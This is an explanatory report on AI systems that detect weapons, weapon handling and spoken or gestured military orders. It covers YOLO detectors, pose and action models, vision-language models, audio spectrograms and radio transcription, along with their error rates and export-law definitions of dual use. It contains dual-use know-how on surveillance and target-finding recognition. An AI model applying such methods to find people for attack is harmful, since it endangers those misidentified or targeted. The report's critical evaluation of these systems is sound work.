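# Dual-Use Concerns in AI That Recognises Weapons and Military Commands from Video and Audio

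## What do these systems recognise, and in what sense are they dual-use?

A recognition model is an AI model that assigns labels such as "rifle" or "order to fire" to images or sound. Developers build one by training a neural network on thousands of examples labelled by people, until its labels for new material mostly match the ones people would give. Weapon detection finds a visible weapon in an image and marks its location, usually with a box. Weapon-handling recognition classifies what a person is doing with the weapon, such as carrying, drawing or aiming it. Other models search sound for command speech, the short orders that direct armed people, whether shouted or sent by radio. Fusion combines the evidence from video and sound into one output, and some systems reduce everything to a threat score, a single number for how dangerous a person or scene is.

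These systems label weapons at different levels of detail. Bajon, in *Deep Learning Small Arms Recognition*, divides the examination of small arms into detection (telling a weapon from an umbrella), recognition (telling an assault rifle from a handgun) and identification (finding the exact model and perhaps the calibre). Many security systems stop at detection. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, built a detector with the single label "weapon", which covers pistols, knives and baseball bats. They reason that any of these would set off the same alert, so the type hardly matters to the person watching.

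Schools buy these systems to get a warning before the first shot. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that four of the state's 24 school systems used AI on their video feeds and six were considering it. Police often receive the alerts too. Ten of the 15 people who received one Maryland school alert in October 2025 worked for the county police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. Armies use object detection on drone footage. This is the purpose of the Pentagon's Project Maven, which *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) cites among the field's military ties. Human-rights investigators could use such models to sort large collections of conflict footage. Bajon proposes a similar use for disarmament work, estimating an armed group's arsenal from photographs on social networks,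 but warns that it would be hard to avoid counting the same rifle twice.

### From camera to action

Suppose a camera and a microphone cover the gate of a fenced compound. At dusk a man lifts a long dark object out of a van, and someone out of view shouts "Fire!" An alert about this scene passes through five stages.

The first stage is capture. The camera produces a stream of still frames and the microphone a sound signal, and no later stage can recover anything hidden behind the van door or drowned out by its engine. At the recognition stage, one model draws a box round the object and labels it "rifle" with a confidence of 0.82, while another labels the shout "order to fire" with a confidence of 0.64. Interpretation turns these labels into an account of what is going on. Software may check that the box persists over several frames and that the shout came at the same moment, and a person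 may look at the picture to see, for example, whether the van is on fire and the shout could have been a warning. At the decision stage, somebody chooses a response on the spot, or the system applies a rule that somebody wrote in advance. Action is the last stage, when a guard locks the gate, calls the police or shoots.

Data capture and recognition can work the same way at a school as at an army base. The two uses differ in how people interpret the labels and what they are prepared to do in response.

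Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software looks for guns in footage from existing security cameras, uses roughly this process. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software estimates how likely a threat is, the company's monitoring staff review anything above a set threshold, and school officials decide whether to involve the police. On 20 October 2025, the software flagged a student sitting outside Kenwood High School in Maryland with a bag of crisps. Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the school system's safety staff had looked at the images, seen no threat and cancelled the alert. The principal, who had opened the video and enlarged the picture, missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17. Police arrived at 7:23. According to a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026, the officers had their guns drawn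 and handcuffed the teenagers.

The software's recognition mistake therefore lasted about two minutes before people corrected it. The harm came from the decision stage, where one person was still working from the uncorrected version.

### What a label can support

An alert labelled "armed threat" combines four claims that each need their own evidence: that a weapon is present, that a person is handling it, that the person intends harm, and that attacking the person would be lawful.

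Strictly, a detector's label shows only that something shaped like a weapon is in view, though this is direct evidence that a weapon is present. Bajon regards telling a real weapon from a replica as the greatest challenge in detection. A missing label is even weaker evidence that no weapon is present because, as the Maryland study notes, video systems cannot identify a gun that the camera cannot see.

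Recognising that someone is handling a weapon usually takes a model trained on movement. Dumitru and Spînu point out that the same still image can belong to a hug or to an altercation, so their system passes two-second clips to a separate model that labels them "normal", "fight" or "vandalism". None of these labels concerns a weapon. A model trained on labelled clips of people drawing and aiming weapons could support the claim about handling about as directly as a detector supports the claim about presence. In practice the two claims can get mixed up, as when the posture of a hand is taken as evidence of an object. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the perceived threat at Kenwood came from the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, which held an item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers.

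No label directly supports a claim about intent. A hunter, a police officer and a murderer can all carry the same rifle in the same way, and the differences between them are mostly outside the frame. The names of systems tend to obscure this. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a model with three labels, for guns, knives and blunt objects, so a cook carrying a kitchen knife across a yard gets the same label as an attacker with a knife.

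*A Tactical Behaviour Recognition Framework Based on Causal Multimodal Reasoning* (Meng, 2025) goes much further and makes intent an output. Its inputs include the software's confidence that it has found a weapon's grip, the angle of the muzzle, the speaker's pitch and words per minute, and how closely the accent matches a regional pattern. Its outputs include a threat score and an "intent confidence", each between 0 and 1. Meng reports that the system identified complete threat chains, from holding a weapon through a spoken command to action, more than 85% of the time on a set of simulated tactical videos. Because the makers of a simulated video decide what the people in it intend, the result suggests that the model can tell some scripted scenes from others, but doesn't show that it can judge a real stranger's intent. Meng also gives fast speech in a commanding tone as an example of what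 should lead to a judgement of threat, although frightened people also talk fast.

Recognising spoken commands has a similar limit. The label "order to fire" can support the claim that somebody spoke certain words, but the sound alone may not reveal who was meant to obey or whether they had weapons.

A label produced by these systems cannot establish whether it would be lawful to attack someone. In war, that legal conclusion depends on matters such as whether the person belongs to the enemy's armed forces or is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, who loses legal protection from attack for as long as that participation lasts. Holding a rifle does not prove either, and a soldier who is trying to surrender may still be holding one.

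### Counting the errors

A recognition model attaches a confidence score to each label, so whoever runs the system has to choose a confidence threshold, the score below which it raises no alert. This choice affects both precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real weapons (or real commands) that produce an alert. A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no weapon or command. This table gives invented counts for one model at two thresholds, run on 1,000 clips of which 20 show a weapon.

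| Confidence threshold | Weapons flagged | Weapons missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 42 | 18 of 60 alerts = 30% | 18 of 20 weapons = 90% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 12 of 15 alerts = 80% | 12 of 20 weapons = 60% |

Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but misses six more weapons. Which threshold is better depends on the response to an alarm. A school that only sends a guard to look might accept the 42 false alarms, but nobody should accept them if the response is to open fire.

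Dumitru and Spînu report a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2% for their detector on 2,191 test images. In live use, the system keeps only detections with a confidence above 0.7 and raises an alert only if a weapon persists over several frames. The precision and recall are good, but about four in five of the test images contained a weapon. Weapons very rarely appear on a school camera, and precision falls as they become rarer.

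A confidence of 0.9 also doesn't mean that the model is right nine times in ten. Bajon trained a small model on 2,316 photographs to sort weapons into six categories. It chose the right category for 80% of 60 new pictures. Its confidence was often close to 100% whether it was right or wrong, and the worst errors came almost entirely from weapons absent from the training photographs. A test of one basic model on 60 pictures doesn't prove much about commercial products, but it is a reason for caution about numbers like the one in the Kenwood lawsuit, which alleges that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%.

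People can also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. The Kenwood lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County's schools were false positives. Matthews reports a narrower finding by the inspector general, that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. Some of the rest involved replicas, or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a replica gun is a reasonable result for a detector that works by shape, even if it is of little use to a principal who wants to know whether anybody is in danger.

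### Three senses of "dual use"

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous abilities in advanced AI, notes that the term "dual-use" has conflicting definitions. US federal regulations have applied it to items with both commercial and military applications, while other writers mean technology that can do both good and harm. For weapon recognition, the distinction between defensive and offensive use also matters. These three distinctions do not always coincide. For example, a police force that uses a weapon detector to pick out protesters for arrest may be putting it to a civil but harmful use, while an army that uses one to avoid shooting a man with a shovel is putting it to a military but beneficial use.

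European export law uses "dual-use" in the civil and military sense. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies the term to goods, software and technology that can serve "both civil and military purposes", expressly including anything that can help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The definition depends on what an item can do, regardless of its maker's intent. Most weapon detectors would seem to meet it, though that alone does not oblige an exporter to get a licence. Dumitru and Spînu, who work at a military academy in Bucharest, recommend their system to armed forces, public institutions and private users, and have published the source code.

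The firms overlap as well. Garcia and Katirai looked at 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found documented military or surveillance ties for 44% of them. This shows how often one organisation serves both markets, but Garcia and Katirai accept that their data do not establish that any particular model moved from one to the other.

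The EU regulation's definition of dual-use goods mentions only civil and military purposes, and police work does not fit neatly into either. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's plain-language summary of the regulation, contrasts civilian needs with uses in "defence, intelligence and law enforcement", which groups the police with the military.

The regulation also addresses benefit and harm, but in a narrower provision. Article 5 requires exporters to get authorisation for certain unlisted cyber-surveillance items if the authorities have warned that the buyer may intend to use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. Cyber-surveillance items are defined as those specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. A gun detector on a school's own cameras does not clearly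 meet this definition.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technology, argues that asking whether a particular product has a good and a bad use is too narrow. Datasets, expertise, standards and routines also move between humanitarian, police, border and military settings, which makes benefit and harm harder to separate. One of its examples is a system for mapping floods that later supports border surveillance. Another, closer to weapon recognition, is a category devised for rescue work that becomes an indicator of a security threat. Different people may then act on the same category.

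The defensive and offensive sense of dual-use depends on whether the user means to defend or attack. The EU definition does not cover this distinction, since a sentry's camera and a targeting drone are both military. Garcia and Katirai give an example from mine clearance. Researchers with NATO funding have developed computer vision methods for finding buried landmines, which caused 6,279 casualties in 2024, nine in ten of them civilians. The same methods could help an advancing army clear a path through a live minefield, though Garcia and Katirai present this as a risk and report no case of it. A model that recognises rifles may be even easier to turn from defence to attack. The model that warns a sentry of an armed man on the road could also run on a drone and find that man for someone who wants to kill him.

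## How does a model recognise weapon handling in video?

Many recent weapon detectors belong to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which dates from 2016 and whose models detect objects in a picture in a single pass through a neural network. To help a model recognise what someone is doing with a weapon, developers add information about the person's body or about how the scene changes from frame to frame.

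### From frame to alert

When a camera films the man at the gate lifting a long dark object out of a van, the software first resizes the frame, often to 640 by 640 pixels, and passes it to the network. Hidayatullah and Tubagus (2026), in *YOLO26*, traced the next steps through the source code of the version that the company Ultralytics released in January 2026. A first group of layers, the backbone, slides small filters across the picture to pick out patterns, and repeatedly halves its width and height. A second group, the neck, combines the coarse results with finer ones so that the network can use both small details and their surroundings. Three "heads" then make predictions for small, medium and large objects.

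Each head works on a grid. Das, Amini and Wu (2025) trained an earlier version, YOLOv11, on pictures of guns for *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*. Its three grids have 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, or 8,400 in all. For every cell, the model proposes a box and scores it for each class it was trained to recognise. Almost all of these scores are close to zero, but several cells near the van may produce boxes labelled "rifle" around the same object. Older versions keep the highest-scoring box and delete the others that overlap it. YOLO26 is trained to produce one box per object, so it can rank the boxes by score and keep the top ones.

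Finally, the software applies the confidence threshold and raises an alert about any box that remains.

A detector can assign only the classes its developers trained it to recognise. If those classes don't include umbrellas, the best it can do with a long dark umbrella is give every class a low score.

### What the scores measure

To test a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. They measure the overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, a ratio known as intersection over union. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Researchers commonly count a box as correct if it has the right label and a ratio of at least 0.5.

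This rule is harder to meet for small objects. Suppose someone draws a box of 16 by 16 pixels around a distant handgun, and the detector's box is the same size but six pixels to the left. The boxes share 160 pixels and together cover 352, so the overlap is 0.45. Under the test, the handgun counts as missed and the detector's box counts as a false detection, though a guard looking at the alert would hardly notice the difference. With boxes of 80 by 80 pixels, the same six-pixel error gives an overlap of 0.86.

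Average precision summarises a detector's performance on one class. Researchers lower the confidence threshold step by step and plot precision against recall. The area under the curve is the average precision, which is 1 if the model ranks every real weapon above every false detection. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision across all classes. "mAP at 50%" uses the overlap rule of 0.5, while a stricter version averages results over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. mAP is useful for comparing models because it covers all confidence thresholds, but a school cannot use it to work out how many false alarms to expect at the one threshold it has chosen.

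Salman and Saleh (2026), in *Real Time Multi-Class Weapon and Physical Aggression Event Detection Using YOLO26*, report some of the best recent scores: a precision of 0.954, a recall of 0.913 and an mAP of 0.955 at 50% overlap, or 0.840 on the stricter measure. They gathered 50,000 pictures, 5,000 for each of ten classes, mostly from online collections and earlier datasets. They used 80% for training, 10% for checking the model during development and the last 10% for testing.

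Only four of the ten classes are firearms or rocket launchers. The others include scissors, hammers and "violence", where the box surrounds people who are fighting. The averages cover all ten classes, so they don't show how much the results differ between them. The model found 99.4% of assault rifles but 86.6% of handguns.

The test pictures also came from the same pool as the training pictures. Salman and Saleh removed duplicates where they could, but they acknowledge that similar images may remain. Uploaders had already rotated, blurred or darkened some of the pictures, and an edited copy of a training picture is easier for a model to classify than a new one. The class counts add up to the full 50,000, so the test apparently includes no scenes without any of the ten classes, although a school camera records such scenes nearly all day.

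Salman and Saleh got a lower score on *YouTube-GDD* (2022), a dataset of gun videos built partly because existing datasets looked so unlike surveillance footage. YOLO26 reached an mAP of 0.754 at 50% overlap, slightly below the 0.767 of the much older YOLOv8. Salman and Saleh trained each model on YouTube-GDD before testing it there, although they call this "cross-dataset validation", so even the 0.754 score reflects performance on familiar kinds of footage. They say the system still needs validation on real CCTV.

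The study is more convincing about speed. When Salman and Saleh moved the trained model from a data-centre chip to a laptop's graphics card, its accuracy barely changed and it still processed about ten frames a second. Anyone who obtains a trained detector, for whatever purpose, therefore doesn't need a data centre to run it.

### Small, blurred and half-hidden weapons

A handgun on CCTV may be only a few pixels long, with the holder's hand covering most of it. A better camera does not always solve the problem, because the detector may shrink the picture. If the software reduces a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, a handgun 47 pixels across shrinks to about 16. It then covers about two cells in each direction on the finest of YOLOv11's grids, and a quarter of one cell on the coarsest. YOLO versions before YOLO26 often ignored very small objects during training. Hidayatullah and Tubagus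 explain that YOLO26 corrects for this by assigning at least four candidate positions to any object smaller than 8 by 8 pixels.

In *CCTV-Gun*, Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well detectors work on footage from cameras not represented in their training data. They used two datasets of staged attacks, the Monash Gun Dataset and the US Real-time Gun detection dataset (USRT), and a third made up of frames of real robberies and shootings from UCF-Crime. They trained five detectors on two of the datasets and tested them on the third, then compared the results with tests in which the training and test images came from the same dataset. This table gives the range of average precision for handguns across the five detectors, on a scale from 0 to 100.

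| Test footage | Average handgun size | Trained on the same dataset | Trained only on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monash (staged) | 25 pixels | 87–92 | 48–61 |
| USRT (staged) | 47 pixels | 37–49 | 16–27 |
| UCF-Crime (real) | 16 pixels | 43–57 | 4–12 |

Detectors trained only on staged attacks were almost useless at finding guns in the real attacks in UCF-Crime. Part of the reason is picture quality, since the UCF-Crime frames measure 320 by 240 pixels. The same detectors also became much worse at finding people in this footage. When Yellapragada and colleagues trained the detectors further on UCF-Crime, four of the five did worse than if they had started from a general-purpose model without the staged gun pictures.

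They also scored the detectors separately on difficult pictures. On 34 UCF-Crime pictures in which something partly hid the handgun, average precision ranged from 21 to 44. The sample is small, and the detectors date from 2023. Newer ones may transfer better, but the high scores in recent studies do not show this unless the test footage comes from cameras not used in training. Dumitru and Spînu got almost the same scores on their validation and test pictures, including an mAP of 0.943 at 50% overlap, and take this as confirmation that their detector generalises well. The match eases the concern that the detector memorised pictures, but it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in a new building if both sets of pictures come from the same sources.

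Video makes it especially easy for near-copies of the training data to end up in the test set. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* takes its images of blunt weapons from 15 scenes, which its authors filmed on a smartphone at 60 frames a second. At that speed, neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a developer puts one in the training set and the next in the test set, the test score partly measures how well the model has memorised its training images.

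### Using the body as a clue

When a weapon is hard to see, the person holding it may be easier to detect. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system based on this idea. The system first runs OpenPose, a program that marks 25 points on each body, such as the neck, elbows and wrists. It uses the elbows and wrists to locate the hands, then crops an image of each. It also draws the body as a stick figure, scaled to remove the effect of distance from the camera. One branch of a neural network processes the hand image, another processes the stick figure, and a final layer combines their outputs to predict whether the hand holds a gun.

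On 300 frames from YouTube videos, this system reached an average precision of 84, against 61 for YOLOv3, a standard detector of the time. Most of the gain came from concentrating on the hands, which raised the score to 79 even without the pose. Adding the pose raised recall from 74% to 84% but lowered precision from 97% to 92%. The system helped most at a distance. When Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues halved the size of the images, YOLOv3 fell to 47, while the pose system scored 88.

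The scoring here is more lenient than in the table above, because the study divides the shared area by the area of the smaller box. A large box round the whole hand can therefore count as a perfect match for the gun inside it. The test frames also came from the same set of 12 YouTube videos as part of the training data. On the unfamiliar Monash footage, the pose system dropped to 35 and YOLOv3 to 20. Pose still helped, but the system missed two-thirds of the handguns.

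Pose can also create false alarms. In one test picture, a person's stance and an object in their right hand led the combined system to report a handgun, while the version that used only the hands correctly detected none. The Kenwood alert seems to have involved a similar mistake. For an investigator, an alert based on posture is weaker evidence of a weapon than one based on a visible barrel, even if both have the same confidence score.

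### Recognising actions over time

*Firearm-related action recognition and object detection dataset for video surveillance systems* (Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) presents 398 clips filmed to train models on movement. Each shows one person for about nine seconds. The handgun class has 141 clips, the machine-gun class 139 and the no-gun class 118. The people with guns carry, aim or reload them in various postures. Those without guns walk, run, look at a phone, drink from a bottle or lift something heavy, so models also train on innocent movements that resemble those of an armed person.

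The clips show only four people, at five locations. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues recommend training on some locations and testing on others, so that a model can't succeed by memorising the background. They also warn that the dataset concentrates on gun-related actions in schools and may not represent other settings.

Das and colleagues used these clips to test a two-stage system. In the first stage, an image model turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a second model processes these lists in sequence and labels the whole clip "Gun" or "No-Gun". In the second stage, YOLOv11 searches the "Gun" clips for the weapon. Skipping the other clips saved time and prevented some false detections.

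Six existing video models correctly labelled between 67% and 95% of the staged clips, and between 65% and 85% of real clips from UCF-Crime. The best versions of the new system scored 100% on the staged clips and 92% on the real ones. But there were only 100 real clips, including those used for training. Das and colleagues tried nine versions of their system on the real clips, with results from 66% to 92%, and picking the best of nine on such a small test tends to overstate its accuracy. They describe splitting the staged clips into training and test sets by percentage, and do not mention reserving any location for the test.

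More basically, the perfect score doesn't measure how well the model recognises weapon handling. The dataset records whether each person is carrying, aiming or reloading, but the experiment reduced these labels to "Gun" and "No-Gun" and used movement to improve weapon detection. A guard would want to know whether a pistol is holstered or raised, and this evidence leaves it unclear how reliably a model can tell the difference on an ordinary camera.

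A project at the US Military Academy at West Point does try to distinguish between weapon activities, but with movement sensors instead of video. *Weapon Activity Recognition* (Hecker, 2025) proposes attaching accelerometers to soldiers' machine guns or having the soldier who assists the gunner carry them. A neural network with a form of memory would then recognise firing, loading, clearing the weapon and changing its barrel. The aim is to help commanders monitor safety and skill during training. In a preliminary test, the model never confused clearing a machine gun with anything else, but Hecker suggests this was because clearing was the only weapon activity in the test.

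Cameras raise more dual-use concern than accelerometers because they can monitor a weapon without its owner's agreement. An accelerometer can only monitor a weapon whose owner has agreed to fit one, so it is of little use for targeting strangers.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and replies in words. An operator can change what it looks for by typing a new question instead of collecting and labelling thousands of pictures. This flexibility is equally useful to a detective searching old footage and to someone searching drone video for armed men.

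*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tests four small open models on UCF-Crime and names drone monitoring and defence among the possible settings for such systems. The researchers took one frame per second and asked the models a yes-or-no question about the crime in that video, such as whether the frame showed fighting. They also checked all 5,909 frames from 65 videos by hand. The first two columns of figures below come from that check, and the last covers all 50 videos in the "shooting" category.

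| Model | Frames showing the crime that it flagged | Other frames that it flagged | Shooting videos that it flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 71% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 97% |

InstructBLIP answered yes to nearly everything, so it missed very little. Qwen2.5-VL answered yes far less often but missed most of the shootings. Its false alarms were concentrated in the crime videos, where the moments before and after an attack can look suspicious. On 50 videos of ordinary activity, it answered yes for fewer than one frame in a thousand.

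The wording of the question also affected the results. When Cavasin and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, the model output "uncertain" for 80% of frames, which the system treated as no alert.

These results may not apply to vision-language models in general, because all four models tested have only about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The questions also concerned crimes, which are harder to judge from one frame than the presence of a gun. Still, the test shows that a fluent answer from a small model, of the kind that might run on a cheap local computer, can be nearly useless as a warning.

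### Detail that the camera never recorded

An operator may want to sharpen a blurred frame before looking for a weapon. Some software does this with a generative model, which has learned from many sharp pictures what fine detail usually looks like. But many different sharp pictures become the same blurred one at low resolution. A pistol, a phone and a cordless drill might all become similar dark smudges.

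Suppose the object in a man's hands is a smudge 16 pixels square, and software enlarges it four times in each direction, turning 256 measured pixels into 4,096. Older methods in effect average the possible originals, so the result is blurry. A generative model produces a sharp image of one plausible original. If it was trained on many pictures of men holding guns in that position, its output may well show a trigger guard and a magazine, even if the man was holding a drill.

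*Hallucination Score* (2025) documents this kind of error in pictures of everyday subjects, including one where the software added feathers to a stone. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, point out that the usual measures of picture quality do not check whether the new details are true to the original. Their own measure does, but it needs a sharp original for comparison, which an investigator with a blurred CCTV frame does not have.

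Meng, whose system for judging intent appeared in the previous section, builds such enhancement into weapon recognition. One network restores grips, magazines and sights in blurred frames, and a second uses those same parts to identify the weapon. The second network cannot distinguish parts the camera recorded from parts the first network drew, so its confidence may rise without new evidence. Meng cites the 2020 pose study as a precedent for locating a gun's grip, magazine and stock, but that study's system locates human joints, not the parts of a gun.

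Neither *Hallucination Score* nor Ryou and colleagues measured how often enhancement turns a harmless object into a weapon. A developer could measure this by filming people holding phones and tools in high resolution, shrinking the footage, enhancing it and counting how many of them then appear to be holding a gun. Until someone has tested a particular system this way, it is safer to run the detector on the original frame and show that frame to whoever has to act on the alert.

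## How does a model recognise a military command in sound and join it to the picture?

At the gate, the person who shouts "Fire!" is out of view, so only the microphone can pick up the order. A microphone also works in the dark and doesn't need a clear line of sight. But a single word is weak evidence. The software has to recognise it, work out when somebody said it and decide whether it relates to the man holding the long dark object.

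### From waveform to label

A microphone records a waveform, a long list of numbers for the air pressure at successive moments. *A Military Audio Dataset for Situational Awareness and Surveillance* (Kim, Yoon and Jung, 2024) describes a common way to turn this list into a label. The software reduces each recording to 16,000 numbers a second and cuts it into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds, with a new slice starting every 10 milliseconds. It then measures the energy in 80 frequency bands for each slice.

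The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates the way people hear pitch. A widely used formula converts a frequency f, in hertz, into mels:

m = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

The step from 500 to 1,000 hertz covers 393 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,500 hertz covers only 114. The bands are therefore narrow at low frequencies, where speech has much of its detail, and wide at high ones. Finally, the software takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, so that the values for a quiet word are not negligible next to those for a loud engine.

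The result is a mel spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one side and frequency along the other. A ten-second clip becomes a grid of 998 by 80 values, which a neural network can classify much as it would a photograph. Several of the networks that Kim and colleagues tested had learned from photographs before the team retrained them on sound. The network's last layer gives each possible label a score, and the network chooses the label with the highest score.

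### Four things to do with a shout

Speech detection finds the parts of a recording in which someone is speaking. Transcription turns that speech into text. Phrase spotting checks the sound only for a short list of set phrases, such as "fire" and "hold your position", so it can use a much smaller model than transcription needs. Voice inference estimates characteristics of the speaker, such as how urgent they sound, their accent or where they come from.

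These four methods support different conclusions, though developers sometimes describe them all as recognising commands. A speech detector gives the same output for an order and a joke. Even a perfect transcript does not show whether "Fire!" was an order or a warning. A phrase spotter set to detect "fire" may respond to "cease fire" unless its developer has also listed the longer phrase. Voice inference is furthest from what a guard needs to know, because frightened people can also sound urgent.

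### What the Military Audio Dataset measures

Kim and colleagues built their dataset to help models recognise dangerous situations from sound. It has 8,075 clips, about 12 hours of audio, in seven classes: communication, gunshots, footsteps, shelling, vehicles, helicopters and fighter jets. The clips come from YouTube, mostly from military training and education videos, and the team left out games and simulations. Five people checked the labels. All the clips from one video went into either the training set or the test set, which keeps near-identical material from appearing in both.

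The best model labelled 91.07% of the 682 test clips correctly. A network with about 5 million parameters scored within two percentage points of one with 88 million, which suggests that a small, cheap device could do a similar job.

The "communication" class, the one relevant to commands, has 1,150 clips. The 89 in the test set last about nine minutes in total. Kim and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the 61 errors involved speech. Even a correct label would show only that someone was talking, because the dataset has no transcripts and its labels do not separate an order from a lecture on map reading. A model trained on these labels learns to detect speech among military noises, which is useful, but not to recognise a command.

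Each clip has one label, for its most prominent sound. If an officer shouts an order during a burst of gunfire, the correct label is probably "gunshot", and the model learns to ignore the voice. This is a further problem because a military user would most want to detect orders given under fire.

Gurny and Quinn (2026), in *Certus Caliber Classification Gunshot Dataset (C3GD)*, criticise the sound quality. A recording with 48,000 measurements a second can hold frequencies up to 24,000 hertz, but they found that many of the dataset's gunshots contain nothing above 16,000 hertz, and later processing cannot restore the lost frequencies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube compresses its audio but doubt that this matters much to a classifier. They are probably right about their own models, because reducing the sound to 16,000 measurements a second removes everything above 8,000 hertz anyway.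 The loss is more serious for anyone who wants to identify a particular gun.

Gurny and Quinn recorded live fire instead, collecting 12,112 clips of 45 firearms in 18 calibres. A standard image network used mel spectrograms to identify the correct calibre in 98% of the test clips. Gurny and Quinn suggest that such recordings could help both soldiers and emergency services, for example by distinguishing the jacketed bullets that armies use from the hollow-point rounds that police use. The 98% figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because at least five microphones recorded each session and the paper doesn't mention whether all the recordings of one shot were kept in the same set, only that the training and test sets were balanced by calibre. Gurny and Quinn also worked in open fields and kept speech out of the clips. Neither dataset therefore gives a model much practice with an order and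 a shot in quick succession, which a system at the gate would have to handle.

### Transcribing orders sent by radio

Radio makes transcription harder. The channel carries a narrow range of frequencies and adds static, and the people using it talk fast, in call signs and clipped phrases that rarely occur elsewhere. Researchers measure a transcript's quality by its word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

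S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number people said. Because added words count as errors, the error rate can exceed 100%. The rate also gives every word the same weight. If someone says "do not fire" and the transcript reads "do fire", the error rate is 33%. It would also be 33% if the transcript read "do not hire", but a person reading that would suspect a mistake.

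Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025), who work for Singapore's air force, further trained OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on 37 hours of air traffic radio in Southeast Asian-accented English. Their paper, *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, compares the result with the original Whisper and with a version that other researchers had tuned on ATCO2, a collection of radio traffic from ten international airports. One of the three test sets, ATCOSIM, consists of simulated air traffic control by German, Swiss and French speakers. The table gives word error rates for the small version of Whisper.

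| Version of Whisper | Southeast Asian radio | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 123% | 96% | 91% |
| Tuned on ATCO2 | 70% | 43% | 54% |
| Tuned on Southeast Asian radio | 10% | 57% | 51% |

The Singaporean version made about one error for every ten words on recordings from its own collection. That is a large improvement, but if the errors fell at random, it would still get a three-word order entirely right only about 73% of the time. On the other two collections, it made more than one error for every two words.

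Accent explains only part of this gap. The collections also differ in place names, set phrases and background noise, and Wee and colleagues attribute the drop to terminology and phraseology as well as accent. Some errors are only differences in format. A recogniser that writes "320" where the reference transcript has "three two zero" can be marked wrong several times for a correct answer. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) reports a mean error rate of 66% on cockpit speech for Whisper's Large-v3 version without further training, and recommends making the format of the text more consistent as well as tuning the model.

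Cleaning up the sound first often fails to improve the transcript. Dargis, Znotins and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on real operational radio traffic in Latvian. Some made the recordings sound better to people, but the transcripts often got worse. Cutting out sections without speech helped more consistently. They concluded that the errors came mostly from the mismatch between this kind of communication and the speech in the models' training data, rather than from poor sound alone.

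Anyone who wants to transcribe a group's radio traffic therefore needs recordings of that group, or of people who talk like them. An air force has plenty of recordings of its own controllers. Wee and colleagues suggest that teams without military recordings could use LiveATC, a public archive of radio traffic at commercial airports. They expect transcription to reduce misunderstandings between controllers and pilots, and to let surveillance staff follow several channels at once with less help from scarce language experts. A model tuned for air traffic control would also work for surveillance if the people being monitored share the controllers' accent and vocabulary.

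### Orders given by hand

Soldiers also give orders by gesture. Rolly's *A Data Capture and Gesture Recognition System to Enable Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a system that a team at the University of Virginia built for the US Army. It lets a person direct a search-and-rescue robot where noise or danger makes speech impractical. A camera records colour and depth, and software selects the most useful frames. A vision-language model, given reference material and instructed to reason in steps, then identifies the person's gesture as one of seven upper-body military gestures, and the robot receives the matching command.

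The system identified the right gesture about 80% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. An error rate of one in five might be tolerable for a slow robot that waits for confirmation, but it would be far too high for a system that treats a raised arm as the signal for an attack. Watching strangers is also harder than the task in these trials, because most arm movements are not orders.

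Gestures are harder to recognise from further away. *GestLLM* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, recognised hand gestures such as the "sign of the horns". GPT-4o was right 92% of the time from 0.7 metres, but its accuracy fell sharply as the person moved away. A second system, which first locates the joints of the hand, stayed accurate up to about 4 metres, the limit of its hand-tracking software. Newer models may work at longer distances, and a whole arm is easier to make out than a finger. A soldier directing a robot can also step closer and repeat the gesture, which a stranger under observation has no reason to do.

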